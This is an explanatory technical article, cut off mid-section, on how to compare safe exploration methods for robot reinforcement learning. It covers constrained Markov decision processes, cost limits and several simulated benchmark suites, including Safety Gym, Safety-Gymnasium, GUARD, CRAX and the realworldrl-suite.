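# Benchmarks and Shared Protocols for Comparing Safe Exploration Methods on Robots

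## What a comparison of safe exploration methods must measure

Safe exploration is learning by trial and error while keeping harmful events rare or absent during the learning itself. A robot learning by trial and error will sometimes make a mistake, which can strip a gearbox or hit someone nearby. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent this. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues noted in their review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) that the literature on safe learning by trial and error grew from tens of publications to more than a thousand within a few years. Benchmarks (fixed tasks and scoring rules) are supposed to show which methods work better.

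Most of the methods are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned a high score. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced an early set of simulated tests, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble parts. At the start of training, the arm may flail.

Suppose the arm's job is to push a peg into a hole. A hundred times a second, the program reads the arm's state (joint angles, joint speeds and the force at the wrist) and picks an action, in this case a set of motor torques. After each step, the program receives a reward, a number that rises as the peg gets closer to the hole, with a bonus when the peg goes in. Each attempt, called an episode, lasts ten seconds, or 1,000 steps, and then the arm returns to its starting pose. The sum of the rewards in an episode is the return. The policy is the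 rule that picks an action from a state. Training means running many episodes and adjusting the policy so that returns go up. The final policy is the one in place when training stops.

To find out whether an untried action works, the program has to try it. A bad action wastes a little computing time in a simulator but has worse consequences on hardware. Learning to walk typically takes tens of millions of interactions, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), and on a physical two-legged robot that would mean months of continuous operation, with worn parts, falls and a person on hand to reset it. The legged research robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) wore holes in its feet while it learned.

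Simulators are only roughly accurate, which is a reason not to train robots only in simulation, even though nearly all recent work on walking starts there. The Open Ant's developers found that some of their simulated policies earned high rewards by rapidly jittering the feet, which the physical robot could not reproduce. Learning on real robots is also no longer unusual. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three physical platforms.

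### The constrained problem

The usual way to write safety into the learning problem is to add a second signal, the cost, alongside the reward. For the arm, let the cost be 1 in every step in which the wrist force exceeds a set limit, and 0 otherwise. Each such step is one violation, a recorded breach of a stated safety condition. The task then becomes a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

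maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] over policies, subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at each step, c is the cost, and E is the average over many episodes run with the same policy. A person chooses the cost limit, d. With d = 25, a safe policy may push too hard in an average of 25 of its 1,000 steps.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward may not make a robot safe. OpenAI's announcement of *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The paper adds that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds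 to which level of safety. A penalty that is too small teaches unsafe behaviour, while one that is too large may prevent the robot from learning anything.

Lagrangian methods, a common family of algorithms, adjust the weight on cost automatically. They maximise (expected return) − λ × (expected cost − d), raising the multiplier λ when the measured cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below. This procedure does not keep the cost under d while λ is still settling. The CMDP has the same gap because its formula describes a policy but not the training run that produced it. Ray and colleagues point out that the framework alone provides no way to evaluate safety during exploration.

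A lab also has to state whether the total cost it reports is discounted. Many definitions discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 0.007 of one at the start, so a discounted total nearly ignores damage late in a long episode. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent simulated benchmark, defines its constraint with discounting but reports undiscounted totals. That seems the right choice for robots, since a late collision does as much damage as an early one.

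### Other meanings of "safe"

Limiting expected cumulative cost is still the most common formulation, as Tomilin and colleagues note. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The table shows the expected-cost limit and the three alternatives that matter most for robots.

| Kind of limit | Condition | What it allows the arm |
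|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | average cost per episode ≤ d | 25 over-force steps per attempt, on average |
| Per-step limit | cost ≤ a threshold at every step | no step above the force limit |
| Chance constraint | probability of a high-cost episode ≤ δ | one attempt in 100 with 25 or more over-force steps |
| Limit on the worst outcomes | average cost of the worst 10% of episodes ≤ d | 25 over-force steps, averaged over the worst tenth of attempts |

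The per-step limit in the table is strict, meaning it must hold with certainty. A softer version caps only the expected cost at each step. Work on planetary exploration and healthcare tends to use the strict limit and to require it even during learning, according to *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Brunke and colleagues rank guarantees similarly, with hard constraints at the top, then constraints that hold with a stated probability, and finally methods that only encourage safety. They include limits on expected cost in this last group.

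The formulations are related but not interchangeable. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to build a chance constraint. For an episode of T + 1 steps and a tolerated probability δ, each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/(T+1) to a total, each safe step subtracts δ/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. The total equals the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the constraint keeps both the expected number of unsafe steps and the probability of having any at or below δ.

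The implication holds in only one direction, because a small chance of a violation does not guarantee a small expected count. An arm that exceeds its force limit in one episode out of 100, but stays above it for 500 steps when it does, has a 1 per cent chance of a violation and an expected count of 5, far more than the 0.01 that the construction would permit. With a limit as loose as d = 25, the inequality does not usefully bound the chance of a violation, because the arm could exceed its force limit for 25 steps in every episode and still pass.

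Averages also hide bad episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is under a limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averages 100. This average over the worst share of episodes is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). They also tested five standard methods on three simulated navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

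Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because most of these policies also broke the limit on average. Their mean costs were 47 or more, so an ordinary report of mean cost would have revealed the violations. The best support for the argument comes from Constrained Policy Optimization on one of the tasks, where its mean cost was 19 but its worst tenth averaged 139. That policy still performed poorly, with a return of 2.9, while the best methods reached about 25.

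A stricter formulation usually lowers return, as Wachi and colleagues observe, and this can make a comparison unfair. A method designed never to break a per-step limit gets no credit for staying below the allowance in a test with d = 25, and staying below it may reduce the method's return.

### Final performance, final safety and harm in training

Whatever the formulation, a comparison must measure three things separately: how well the final policy does the task, how safe that policy is, and how much harm occurred during training. Papers often merge them, and an invented example shows why that is a mistake. Method A adjusts a penalty as it learns. Method B trains with a safety filter, which changes actions that look unsafe before they reach the robot, and the lab switches the filter off for the final test.

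| Peg-insertion arm, d = 25 | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the final policy | 90 | 75 |
| Cost per episode of the final policy | 8 | 15 |
| Violations over 1,000 training episodes | 60,000 | 9,000 |

If a report compared only the final policies, A would win on both counts. That may be the correct verdict for a lab that trains in simulation, but A is probably unusable for a lab that trains on the only arm it owns, because A averaged 60 over-force steps per episode while learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise states that a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly is not acceptable.

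In experiments too, a method can learn quickly or finish within the cost limit yet exceed that limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods through training on eight simulated tasks. P3O, which raises its penalty when cost exceeds the limit, had the best average score for learning quickly, but it also overshot the limit the most during training on every task but one. On a task in which a simulated humanoid must run under a speed limit, all four methods satisfied the limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within the limit throughout but barely learned the task.

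A robot that stands still rarely hits anything, so a low cost means little unless the return is also reported. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a new method in simulated driving. On the hardest setting, the method cut the rate of catastrophes from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. But 28.6 per cent of its episodes had zero cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2 per cent for the baseline (the existing method run for comparison). Some of the apparent safety may have come from the car hardly moving.

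A theoretical guarantee that the final policy is safe does not always cover training either. Wachi and colleagues record which published methods guarantee safety during training and which do so only after convergence, when learning has settled. Among the methods they list that learn by interaction under an expected-cost limit, only one has a guarantee that covers training. Such guarantees are the norm among methods built on strict per-step limits, but they can slow learning. The safety layer examined in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the robot within its constraints but has this effect, most of all in the early stages.

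### What has to match between two labs

In 2019 Ray and colleagues complained that papers on safe exploration used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made methods hard to compare. Some papers judged learning curves by eye and preferred the one with fewer spikes in cost, while others counted every entry into an unsafe state. Two years later Brunke and colleagues found similar inconsistency across robotics. Some methods had been tested only on abstract numerical examples and others in simulation or on real robots, and only a minority of published work included open code.

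Methods must be compared on the same task, because small differences in the task can affect results more than one might expect. Tetteh and Fleming kept the method fixed and varied the number of hazards in one navigation task. Going from one hazard to eight left the return near 27 but raised the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes from 40.9 to 176.9. They did only one training run per setting, so the exact figures deserve little weight. On hardware, the robot is also part of the task. In the *Physical Atari* (2026) experiments, where robots learned to play video games, swapping one robot body for another of the same design measurably changed performance.

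Labs must also agree on what counts as a violation. Suppose the arm incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it exceeds the force limit. Pressing on the table slightly over the limit for two seconds, or 200 steps, then scores 200, while a single sharp blow lasting one step scores 1. A cost that grows with the force would reverse the order. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, warns that a cost limit is meaningful only to the extent that the cost tracks the physical hazard.

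Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. Brunke and colleagues stress that any safety guarantee depends on what the designer assumed or knew beforehand. In their demonstrations, a controller for a simulated quadrotor started from a flawed model, with mass and inertia 50 per cent too high, and corrected it using 800 samples, or 80 seconds of data. Reinforcement learning methods, which usually start without a model, each used more than nine hours of simulated time to balance a pole on a cart. The tasks differ, so these figures cannot be used to rank the methods, but a table listing only violations would leave out the advantage of starting with a model.

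Methods must also be compared after the same amount of training experience. Tetteh and Fleming decline to compare returns between versions of their own method on one task, because one version had trained for 500,000 steps and the others for a million. Matching experience matters even more when measuring harm during training, because a longer run gives the robot more chances to cause harm. The cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps, only partly corrects for differences in run length.

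Differences in tuning can affect results more than the differences between methods that a comparison is meant to measure. Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting shared by three methods, a cap on how far each update may move the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward on a box-pushing task from 25–34 to 81–82, while the cost stayed within a point of the limit. A lab that tuned its own method but left the baseline at its defaults could report a gain of that size and wrongly credit it to a new idea about safety. On a real robot, the tuning runs also cause violations. *Who Improves the Robot?* notes that physical risk builds up in rejected trials and resets too, so counting only from the final, tuned run leaves out some of the risk.

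Finally, labs need to disclose outside help. A person may catch the arm before it hits the table, or a supervising program may briefly take over. Each intervention prevents a violation that the learner was about to cause, and if the lab doesn't report it, the policy looks safer than it is. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulation study in which a recovery controller steps in when a robot is about to fall, sensibly counts falls during training with the controller on and measures the final reward with it off. Recovery controllers can also increase the number of falls. Those that caught too few falls led to roughly three times as many as ordinary training without help.

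## Choosing a simulated suite with cost limits

Labs that use the same suite of simulated tasks share the same tasks and the same definition of a violation. The usual reference point is Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019. Later suites have borrowed its robots, tasks and code. Safety Gym does not set the cost limit that decides whether a policy passes.

### Inside Safety Gym

Safety Gym runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each environment puts one robot in an arena with one task. The simplest robot, Point, moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk as well as to avoid things.

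The tasks are simple too. In Goal, the robot moves to a marked spot, and a new spot appears once it arrives. In Button, it presses the highlighted button out of several. In Push, it moves a box to a target. The robot earns reward for both progress and finishing.

Five kinds of object can make a step unsafe. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can cross but should not. Vases are small movable blocks that represent fragile objects, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects that the robot must avoid. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also makes a step unsafe.

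Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels, with no unsafe objects at level 0, some at level 1 and many at level 2. Of the 27 environments, 18 have constraints and 9 do not. A lab can use those 9 to check that its learner can do the task before adding constraints. What counts as a violation also changes between levels. In Goal, for example, hitting a vase incurs a cost at level 2 but not at level 1. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one safe route.

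In these environments, the cost is 1 in any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The software can report a separate cost for each kind of object, but Ray and colleagues combine them into one signal in their experiments. A step therefore has a cost of 1 whether the robot runs into a gremlin, crosses the edge of a painted circle, or does both.

Safety Gym does not set the cost limit, d, because its designers regard that as a decision for whoever is building the system. Their experiments use d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, a value that several later suites kept. A claim that a policy "satisfies the constraint on Safety Gym" therefore means little unless the lab also states d. A limit of 25 is lenient for hardware. The Point and Car robots train for 10 million steps, so a learner that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would take 250,000 unsafe steps.

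### How Safety Gym ranks methods

During training, Ray and colleagues track the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, a choice they admit is debatable. Any policy that breaks the cost limit ranks below every policy that keeps to it, however high its return.

If two policies keep to the limit after equal training, one dominates the other when it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. Both hypothetical methods for the peg-insertion arm finished under the limit, but A had the higher return and B had far fewer violations during training, so neither dominates. The lab has to decide whether return or training violations matter more, which seems right because the answer depends on whether it trains on hardware.

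Returns in different environments are on different scales, so averaging them directly would make no sense. Ray and colleagues first divide by the results of an unconstrained learner, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which here ignores cost altogether:

- return score = return ÷ PPO's return
- violation score = max(0, cost − d) ÷ (PPO's cost − d)
- cost-rate score = cost rate ÷ PPO's cost rate

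The second denominator has a tiny minimum value in case PPO stays within the limit. Suppose the limit d is 25, PPO has a cost of 75 and a new method has a cost of 35. The new method is 10 over the limit and PPO is 50 over, so the new method's violation score is 0.2. Methods with costs of 5 and 25 would both score 0.

### What the first results showed

The table gives average scores over the 18 constrained environments, with three seeds (independent training runs) in each. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), a second unconstrained learner, restricts how far each update can move the policy. CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) adds a cost limit to TRPO.

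| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned more than three times the return of PPO-Lagrangian but ranks below it because its average cost was well over the limit. The 2017 paper that introduced CPO had reported the opposite. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, using approximations of how a change in the policy will affect return and cost. Ray and colleagues blame errors in those approximations and infer that their environments are harder than the ones in earlier tests of CPO. A Lagrangian method makes errors too, but it keeps raising its multiplier while the measured cost is too high, which probably explains why it recovers. However, Ray and colleagues left out a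 component of the published CPO, a learned predictor of failures, and tuned all the methods by hand.

On average, PPO-Lagrangian gave up 76 per cent of PPO's return for safety, but this average combines very different results for different robots. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.565 on return with Point, 0.374 with Car and 0.054 with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.0 with Doggo, so it had learned nothing useful there. CPO did earn a return with Doggo, at 0.552, but its violation score was 1.065, slightly worse than that of a learner that ignores cost.

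The choice of environments can also change a ranking. Over all 18 environments, neither Lagrangian method dominates, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. Ray and colleagues suggest a smaller set of six for labs with limited computing power. On those six, TRPO-Lagrangian does dominate, with a return of 0.565 against PPO-Lagrangian's 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. The 0.001 difference in cost rate, from three seeds, is surely noise, but it still counts under the rule as written.

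### New engines, robots and hazards

MuJoCo was proprietary when Safety Gym came out. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) therefore provides 16 environments built on PyBullet, a free physics engine. By the time the report appeared, DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would open-source it, so the original reason for the suite had mostly gone. The suite still has features that Safety Gym lacks, including a quadrotor drone and a task in which the robot runs between two boundaries under a speed limit.

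Safety Gym also became awkward to install because it depends on mujoco-py, a software library that received no updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removed that dependency and added a realistic racing car, a four-legged ant, tasks with speed limits, camera images, and settings where several learners control parts of one body.

One constraint added in the new suite resembles a real hardware limit. Two simulated hands throw and catch a ball, and a forefinger joint that can swing 20 degrees either way must stay within 10. The new suite also adjusts the models of Point and Car, which had oscillated too much. The change was sensible, but Point scores from the old and new suites come from slightly different robots.

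*GUARD* offers the widest choice of robot bodies. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built it on Safety Gym's code, but objected that Safety Gym had no arms or drones and that its contact physics was crude. GUARD has arms with three and six joints, a drone, a humanoid and several other walkers, with 72 preset combinations of robot, task and hazard. Some hazards float in three dimensions, and others, called ghosts, slowly pursue the robot.

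Ghosts and ordinary hazards follow the same cost rule, so replacing eight hazards with eight ghosts makes the test harder without changing what counts as a violation. In GUARD's experiments, the swap raised the cost of unconstrained TRPO for every robot. It also widened the gap in cost between some of the constrained methods, which makes ghosts useful for telling methods apart.

### The same limit can mean different things

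Cost limits differ between suites. Bullet-Safety-Gym sets one for each environment, with 25 in nine of them, 10 in three, and 0.2 in the four where the robot collects apples and avoids bombs. GUARD's experiments use a target of zero. The experiments in Safety-Gymnasium and in CRAX, the 2026 benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, use a limit of 25 throughout.

The same cost limit can be stricter in one task than in another because episode lengths differ. In Bullet-Safety-Gym's running task, the ball has 250 steps per episode and the ant has 1,000, both with a limit of 25. That permits an average cost of 0.1 per step for the ball and 0.025 for the ant. CRAX has episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps, so its uniform limit of 25 is ten times as strict per step in the longest tasks as in the shortest. Some of its costs also grow with the severity of the violation, such as how far a humanoid's body rises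 above a low ceiling, so the limit in those tasks is not a count of unsafe steps.

Suites also score cost differently. Ji and colleagues divide cost by the limit, so 1 means exactly at the limit. With a limit of 25, costs of 5 and 24 become 0.2 and 0.96, while Safety Gym's violation score would be 0 for both. The ratio is more informative for a single task but riskier to average, since a very safe result can cancel an unsafe one. TRPO-Lagrangian's average over the six speed-limit tasks is 0.98, which is within the limit, but its cost on the humanoid was 2.38 times the limit.

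Dividing returns by PPO's can also mislead, because PPO may not have learned the task. In one of Safety-Gymnasium's box-pushing environments, PPO earned a return of only 0.82. A constrained method called RCPO earned 4.35 while staying within the cost limit, for a return score of 5.30. One such score can distort an average over many tasks. GUARD caps the ratio at 1, which prevents this but hides any real improvement over unconstrained PPO. Labs should publish raw returns and costs next to the normalised ones.

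### Later tests of the same methods

Later results only partly support Safety Gym's findings on CPO. Gronauer found that CPO could meet the limit if the exploration noise, the random variation added to the learner's actions, shrank steadily to zero during training. CPO's final policies exceeded the limit in 3 of the 16 environments, the same number as TRPO-Lagrangian's. TRPO-Lagrangian still performed best overall, beating the other constrained methods in 10 of the 16.

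This was not a controlled test of the noise explanation. The environments differed from Safety Gym's, and Gronauer tuned the settings separately for each one because no single configuration worked everywhere. Still, the result shows that CPO can perform poorly because of how a lab runs it.

Zhao and colleagues got results closer to Safety Gym's. CPO and a related method kept their returns close to those of unconstrained TRPO but became less safe as the robots grew more complex. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, but their returns were lower as a result. None of these methods reached zero violations, even when the target was zero.

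GUARD also tests two safety filters. They did well with the arms, where Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task, and badly with the ant, whose motion is harder to predict. The filters need data, so Zhao and colleagues let them train without constraints for the first third of each run. A study of safe exploration should count the violations from that period against the method, though unconstrained training may be acceptable in simulation.

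How much return a robot loses for safety depends heavily on the task. On Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98 per cent less cost than PPO and 45 per cent less return. When Doggo had to reach goals among hazards, the same method had zero cost but only 5 per cent of PPO's return. A robot under a speed limit can do much the same thing more slowly, but one among hazards has to learn a different route and may learn to stay still instead.

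Bullet-Safety-Gym scores only the policy at the end of training. Gronauer defends this for labs that train in simulation and then move the policy to a robot, and leaves safe exploration out of scope. He still notes that no method avoided violations throughout training, and suggests that this whole family of methods, which learn only from fresh experience gathered with the current policy, may be unsuitable for exploration on real robots. Ray and colleagues had similarly argued that a learner with no memory of past experience and no model of its surroundings must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

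### Simulation on graphics processors

Safety-Gymnasium runs most of its tasks on ordinary processors, while CRAX runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. When Tomilin and colleagues ran Safety-Gymnasium on their own hardware, its speed levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 simulated steps per second, depending on the task. CRAX peaked at about 340,000 steps per second for a humanoid and about a million for two simpler robots, or 25 to 180 times as fast. The full set of CRAX experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor, and the same amount of training in Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year.

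CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Three involve moving around an arena, four involve walking or running under some restriction, and one involves reaching for a target with a two-link arm. The restrictions cover hazards, speed, height, boundaries and contact between particular feet and the ground. Each method trains for 500 million steps with ten seeds, and a final policy passes if its average cost is below 25. For each of the 24 combinations of task and level, the win in the table goes to the passing method with the highest return.

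| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Share of combinations passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | adjusts a penalty according to measured cost | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | does the same, with a controller that steadies the penalty | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | shows the robot how much of its cost allowance is left | 1 | 25% |
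| P3O | raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | limits each policy update and bounds the expected cost | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

No method dominated. P3O won most often but exceeded the cost limit in more than a quarter of the combinations. PPOLag exceeded it only once, with a cost of 25.3, but rarely had the best return. FOCOPS did well at moving around arenas but poorly at walking.

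The wins should be interpreted with care. On the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return of any constrained method, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit, so PPOLag won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Ray and colleagues would accept a violation within the noise, and under their rule FOCOPS would probably have won. On the hardest task for a six-legged robot, P3O won without solving the task. Its return was 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO, which ignores the limit.

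PPO won its two tasks for a different reason. It ignores cost, but its ordinary behaviour on those tasks stayed under the limit of 25 anyway, so the limit had no effect. A lab can use such tasks to compare how well methods learn, but not how safe they are. It should first run an unconstrained learner on each task, and where that learner stays under the limit, either drop the task or lower the limit.

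The ranking also depends on tuning. FOCOPS ranked above PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O, but all three overtook it with the smaller cap on policy updates that more than doubled returns on the box-pushing task.

CRAX can also replace the robot's usual sensor readings with camera images, which are closer to what many real robots have. On five of the eight tasks, none of the tested methods, including PPO, learned anything useful from images. On the other three, images lowered the return and made the cost limit harder to meet.

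### Which suite for which question

A lab should start from the question it wants to answer and accept the drawbacks of the suite that fits.

| Suite | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | repeating older results | relies on a software library that no longer receives updates |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | judging final policies, including for a drone | its published scores leave out violations during training |
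| Safety-Gymnasium | comparison with a large body of published work; joint limits | slow when a study needs many runs |
| GUARD | arms, drones and hazards that pursue the robot | safety filters train without constraints at first |
| CRAX | large studies with many seeds and settings | some limits do not bind; some collision types are missing |

Scores from one suite are not directly comparable with scores from another. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made most of their inherited tasks harder, and they warn against comparing their results with published Safety-Gymnasium figures. The exception is an ant running under a speed limit, a task they matched as closely as they could. After 2 million steps of training with PPO-Lagrangian, the ant's return was about 3,000 and its cost was close to 25 in both suites.

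During training, though, the return levelled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and the cost overshot the limit by less in CRAX. The two versions handle contacts differently, and their implementations of the learning method also differ. So even when two suites produce similar final policies, the amount of harm during training, which matters most for safe exploration, can differ. A new method and its baselines therefore need to run in the same suite.

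### Point robots and physical robots

A method's success at steering a dot around painted circles may show very little about how it would perform on a machine that can break. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. They say they kept some tasks simple so that researchers could try out ideas quickly before moving to harder tasks, and because Point separates the problem of staying safe from the problem of learning to move.

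The Doggo results support the second reason. Unconstrained learners got Doggo to walk and reach its goals, and Lagrangian methods kept Point within the limit while earning a fair return, but the same Lagrangian methods failed with Doggo. Together, these results suggest that the difficulty lies in combining walking with the constraint, which the Doggo failure alone could not show. This is a good reason to use Point as a diagnostic tool. If a method cannot keep Point out of the circles, there is little reason to risk testing it on a robot arm. Success with Point is much weaker evidence of how a method will perform on hardware, because the simulation omits so much of what makes hardware difficult.

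More elaborate simulated robots do not fill that gap. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer well to complex real applications, and Zhao and colleagues list more realistic robot models as future work. None of the five suites comes with a limit on contact force, the constraint in the peg-insertion example. A collision adds to the cost, but the robot starts the next episode undamaged.

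Sensing is also easier than in reality. By default, Safety Gym calculates distance readings directly from object positions and gives the robot a separate set for each kind of object, so the robot never has to distinguish goals from hazards.

The amount of practice is also unrealistic for a physical robot. The simulated humanoid in CRAX picks an action every 0.015 seconds, so 500 million steps would take 87 days of continuous movement, not counting the time to pick the robot up after each fall.

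## Adding robot faults and prior models to the test

Late commands and failing sensors are common on physical robots, but the suites built around cost limits mostly leave them out. Safety Gym also gives the learner no equations for how its robot moves, although an engineer with a real robot would usually have some. The realworldrl-suite, from Google and DeepMind, adds such faults to simulated robots. The safe-control-gym, from the University of Toronto, supplies the equations of motion to any method that can use them. This lets researchers test reinforcement learning against methods from control engineering, but it also makes a fair comparison harder.

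### Delays, noise and broken sensors

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, list nine challenges that hold reinforcement learning back on real systems:

1. learning from little data on the live system
2. delays in sensors, motors or rewards
3. large numbers of state and action variables
4. constraints that the system should rarely or never break
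5. conditions that the learner cannot observe, or that change over time
6. rewards with several parts, or with a poor specification
7. little time to choose each action
8. learning only from logs of past operation
9. explaining the policy to the people who run the system

The suite covers all but the last challenge. It adds the others to existing simulated tasks, and the experiments use four of these tasks. In one, a cart must swing up a hinged pole and balance it. In the other three, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid must walk.

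The software creates delays by holding data in a queue between the robot and the learner. With an action delay of nine steps, the robot carries out each command nine steps after the learner chose it. With an observation delay of nine steps, the learner sees the robot as it was nine steps earlier. Delays can cause violations even under an otherwise good policy. If the peg-insertion arm had both delays, it would not react to excessive force until 18 steps after the force crossed the limit, so a single slip could use up most of an allowance of 25.

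Noise is a random amount added to each command or sensor reading. A stuck sensor repeats its last value for a set number of steps, while a dropped one reads zero. Each reading fails independently, so the same setting is harsher on a robot with more sensors. With a 1 per cent chance per step, at least one of the cart-pole's five readings would stick in about 5 per cent of steps, compared with 49 per cent for the humanoid, which has 67 readings.

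The suite can also change the robot's body between episodes, for example by altering the length of the pole. The value can be random, or drift upwards to a limit and then reset, like a part that wears out until someone replaces it. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained a policy on an unchanging body and then altered it, the policy often failed completely.

Most of these faults had a limited effect on performance when applied alone at mild settings. Delayed rewards mattered least, and on most tasks performance did not drop much until the delay reached 100 steps. The combined tasks apply the faults together, at three levels.

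| Fault | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay and observation delay (each) | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Reward delay | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Steps for which each action repeats | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Noise on actions and readings (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Chance that a reading sticks, and for how long | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
| Chance that a reading drops out, and for how long | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
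| Pole length (normally 1.0) | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |
| Meaningless extra readings | 10 | 20 | 50 |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG and DMPO, which were among the strongest learners of the time on tasks of this kind. Each had five seeds and 30,000 episodes per task. The next table gives the average return of D4PG, then of DMPO, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Task | No faults | Easy | Medium | Hard |
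|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 860 / 859 | 482 / 464 | 175 / 156 | 108 / 138 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 / 978 | 514 / 474 | 75 / 65 | 60 / 63 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 / 998 | 788 / 568 | 268 / 180 | 281 / 145 |
| Humanoid | 934 / 788 | 103 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 1.4 |

The easy level combines faults at settings that had each left performance close to its best when applied alone. Together, the faults roughly halved the return on the cart-pole and the walker. The easy level is probably the most useful for comparing methods, because both learners scored about 1 on the medium and hard humanoid tasks and their scores didn't separate them.

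The combined tasks leave out the safety constraints, which is a larger gap for safe exploration. They measure how much return a learner loses to faults but not how many more violations it commits. The software lets a lab turn on constraints and delays together, as one of the suite's code examples does.

### Constraints that the learner ignored

Each robot in the realworldrl-suite has its own set of constraints. The four-legged robot and the humanoid have a limit on the force at their feet, which is closer to the peg-insertion arm's force limit than anything in the navigation suites. The cart-pole has three constraints:

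| Constraint | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Position | x_l < x < x_r | the cart stays between two points on its track |
| Acceleration | ẍ < A_max | the cart does not accelerate too hard |
| Balance velocity | \|θ\| > θ_L or θ̇ < θ̇_V | the pole moves slowly when it is nearly upright |

x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle from upright, and dots mark rates of change. The third constraint lets the pole move fast while it swings up, since the speed limit applies only within an angle θ_L of upright.

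The safety coefficient, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strict all the constraints are. At 1, the constraints keep their original values. Lower coefficients make them stricter, and at 0 the task probably has no solution. The experiments used coefficients of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues counted violations of each constraint separately throughout training, which is more informative than Safety Gym's single combined signal. But the learner in this experiment ignored the constraints, so its violations rose as the coefficient fell only because the limits became stricter. The experiment therefore shows how demanding each setting is, but not how safely any method explores. The published plots show violations per episode after learning had settled, not the total over training. They also show when in an episode violations tend to occur. On the cart-pole, violations were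 more frequent while the cart swung back and forth.

A second experiment gave the learner a reason to respect the constraints, through a mixed reward:

r_m = (1 − α) r_b + α r_c

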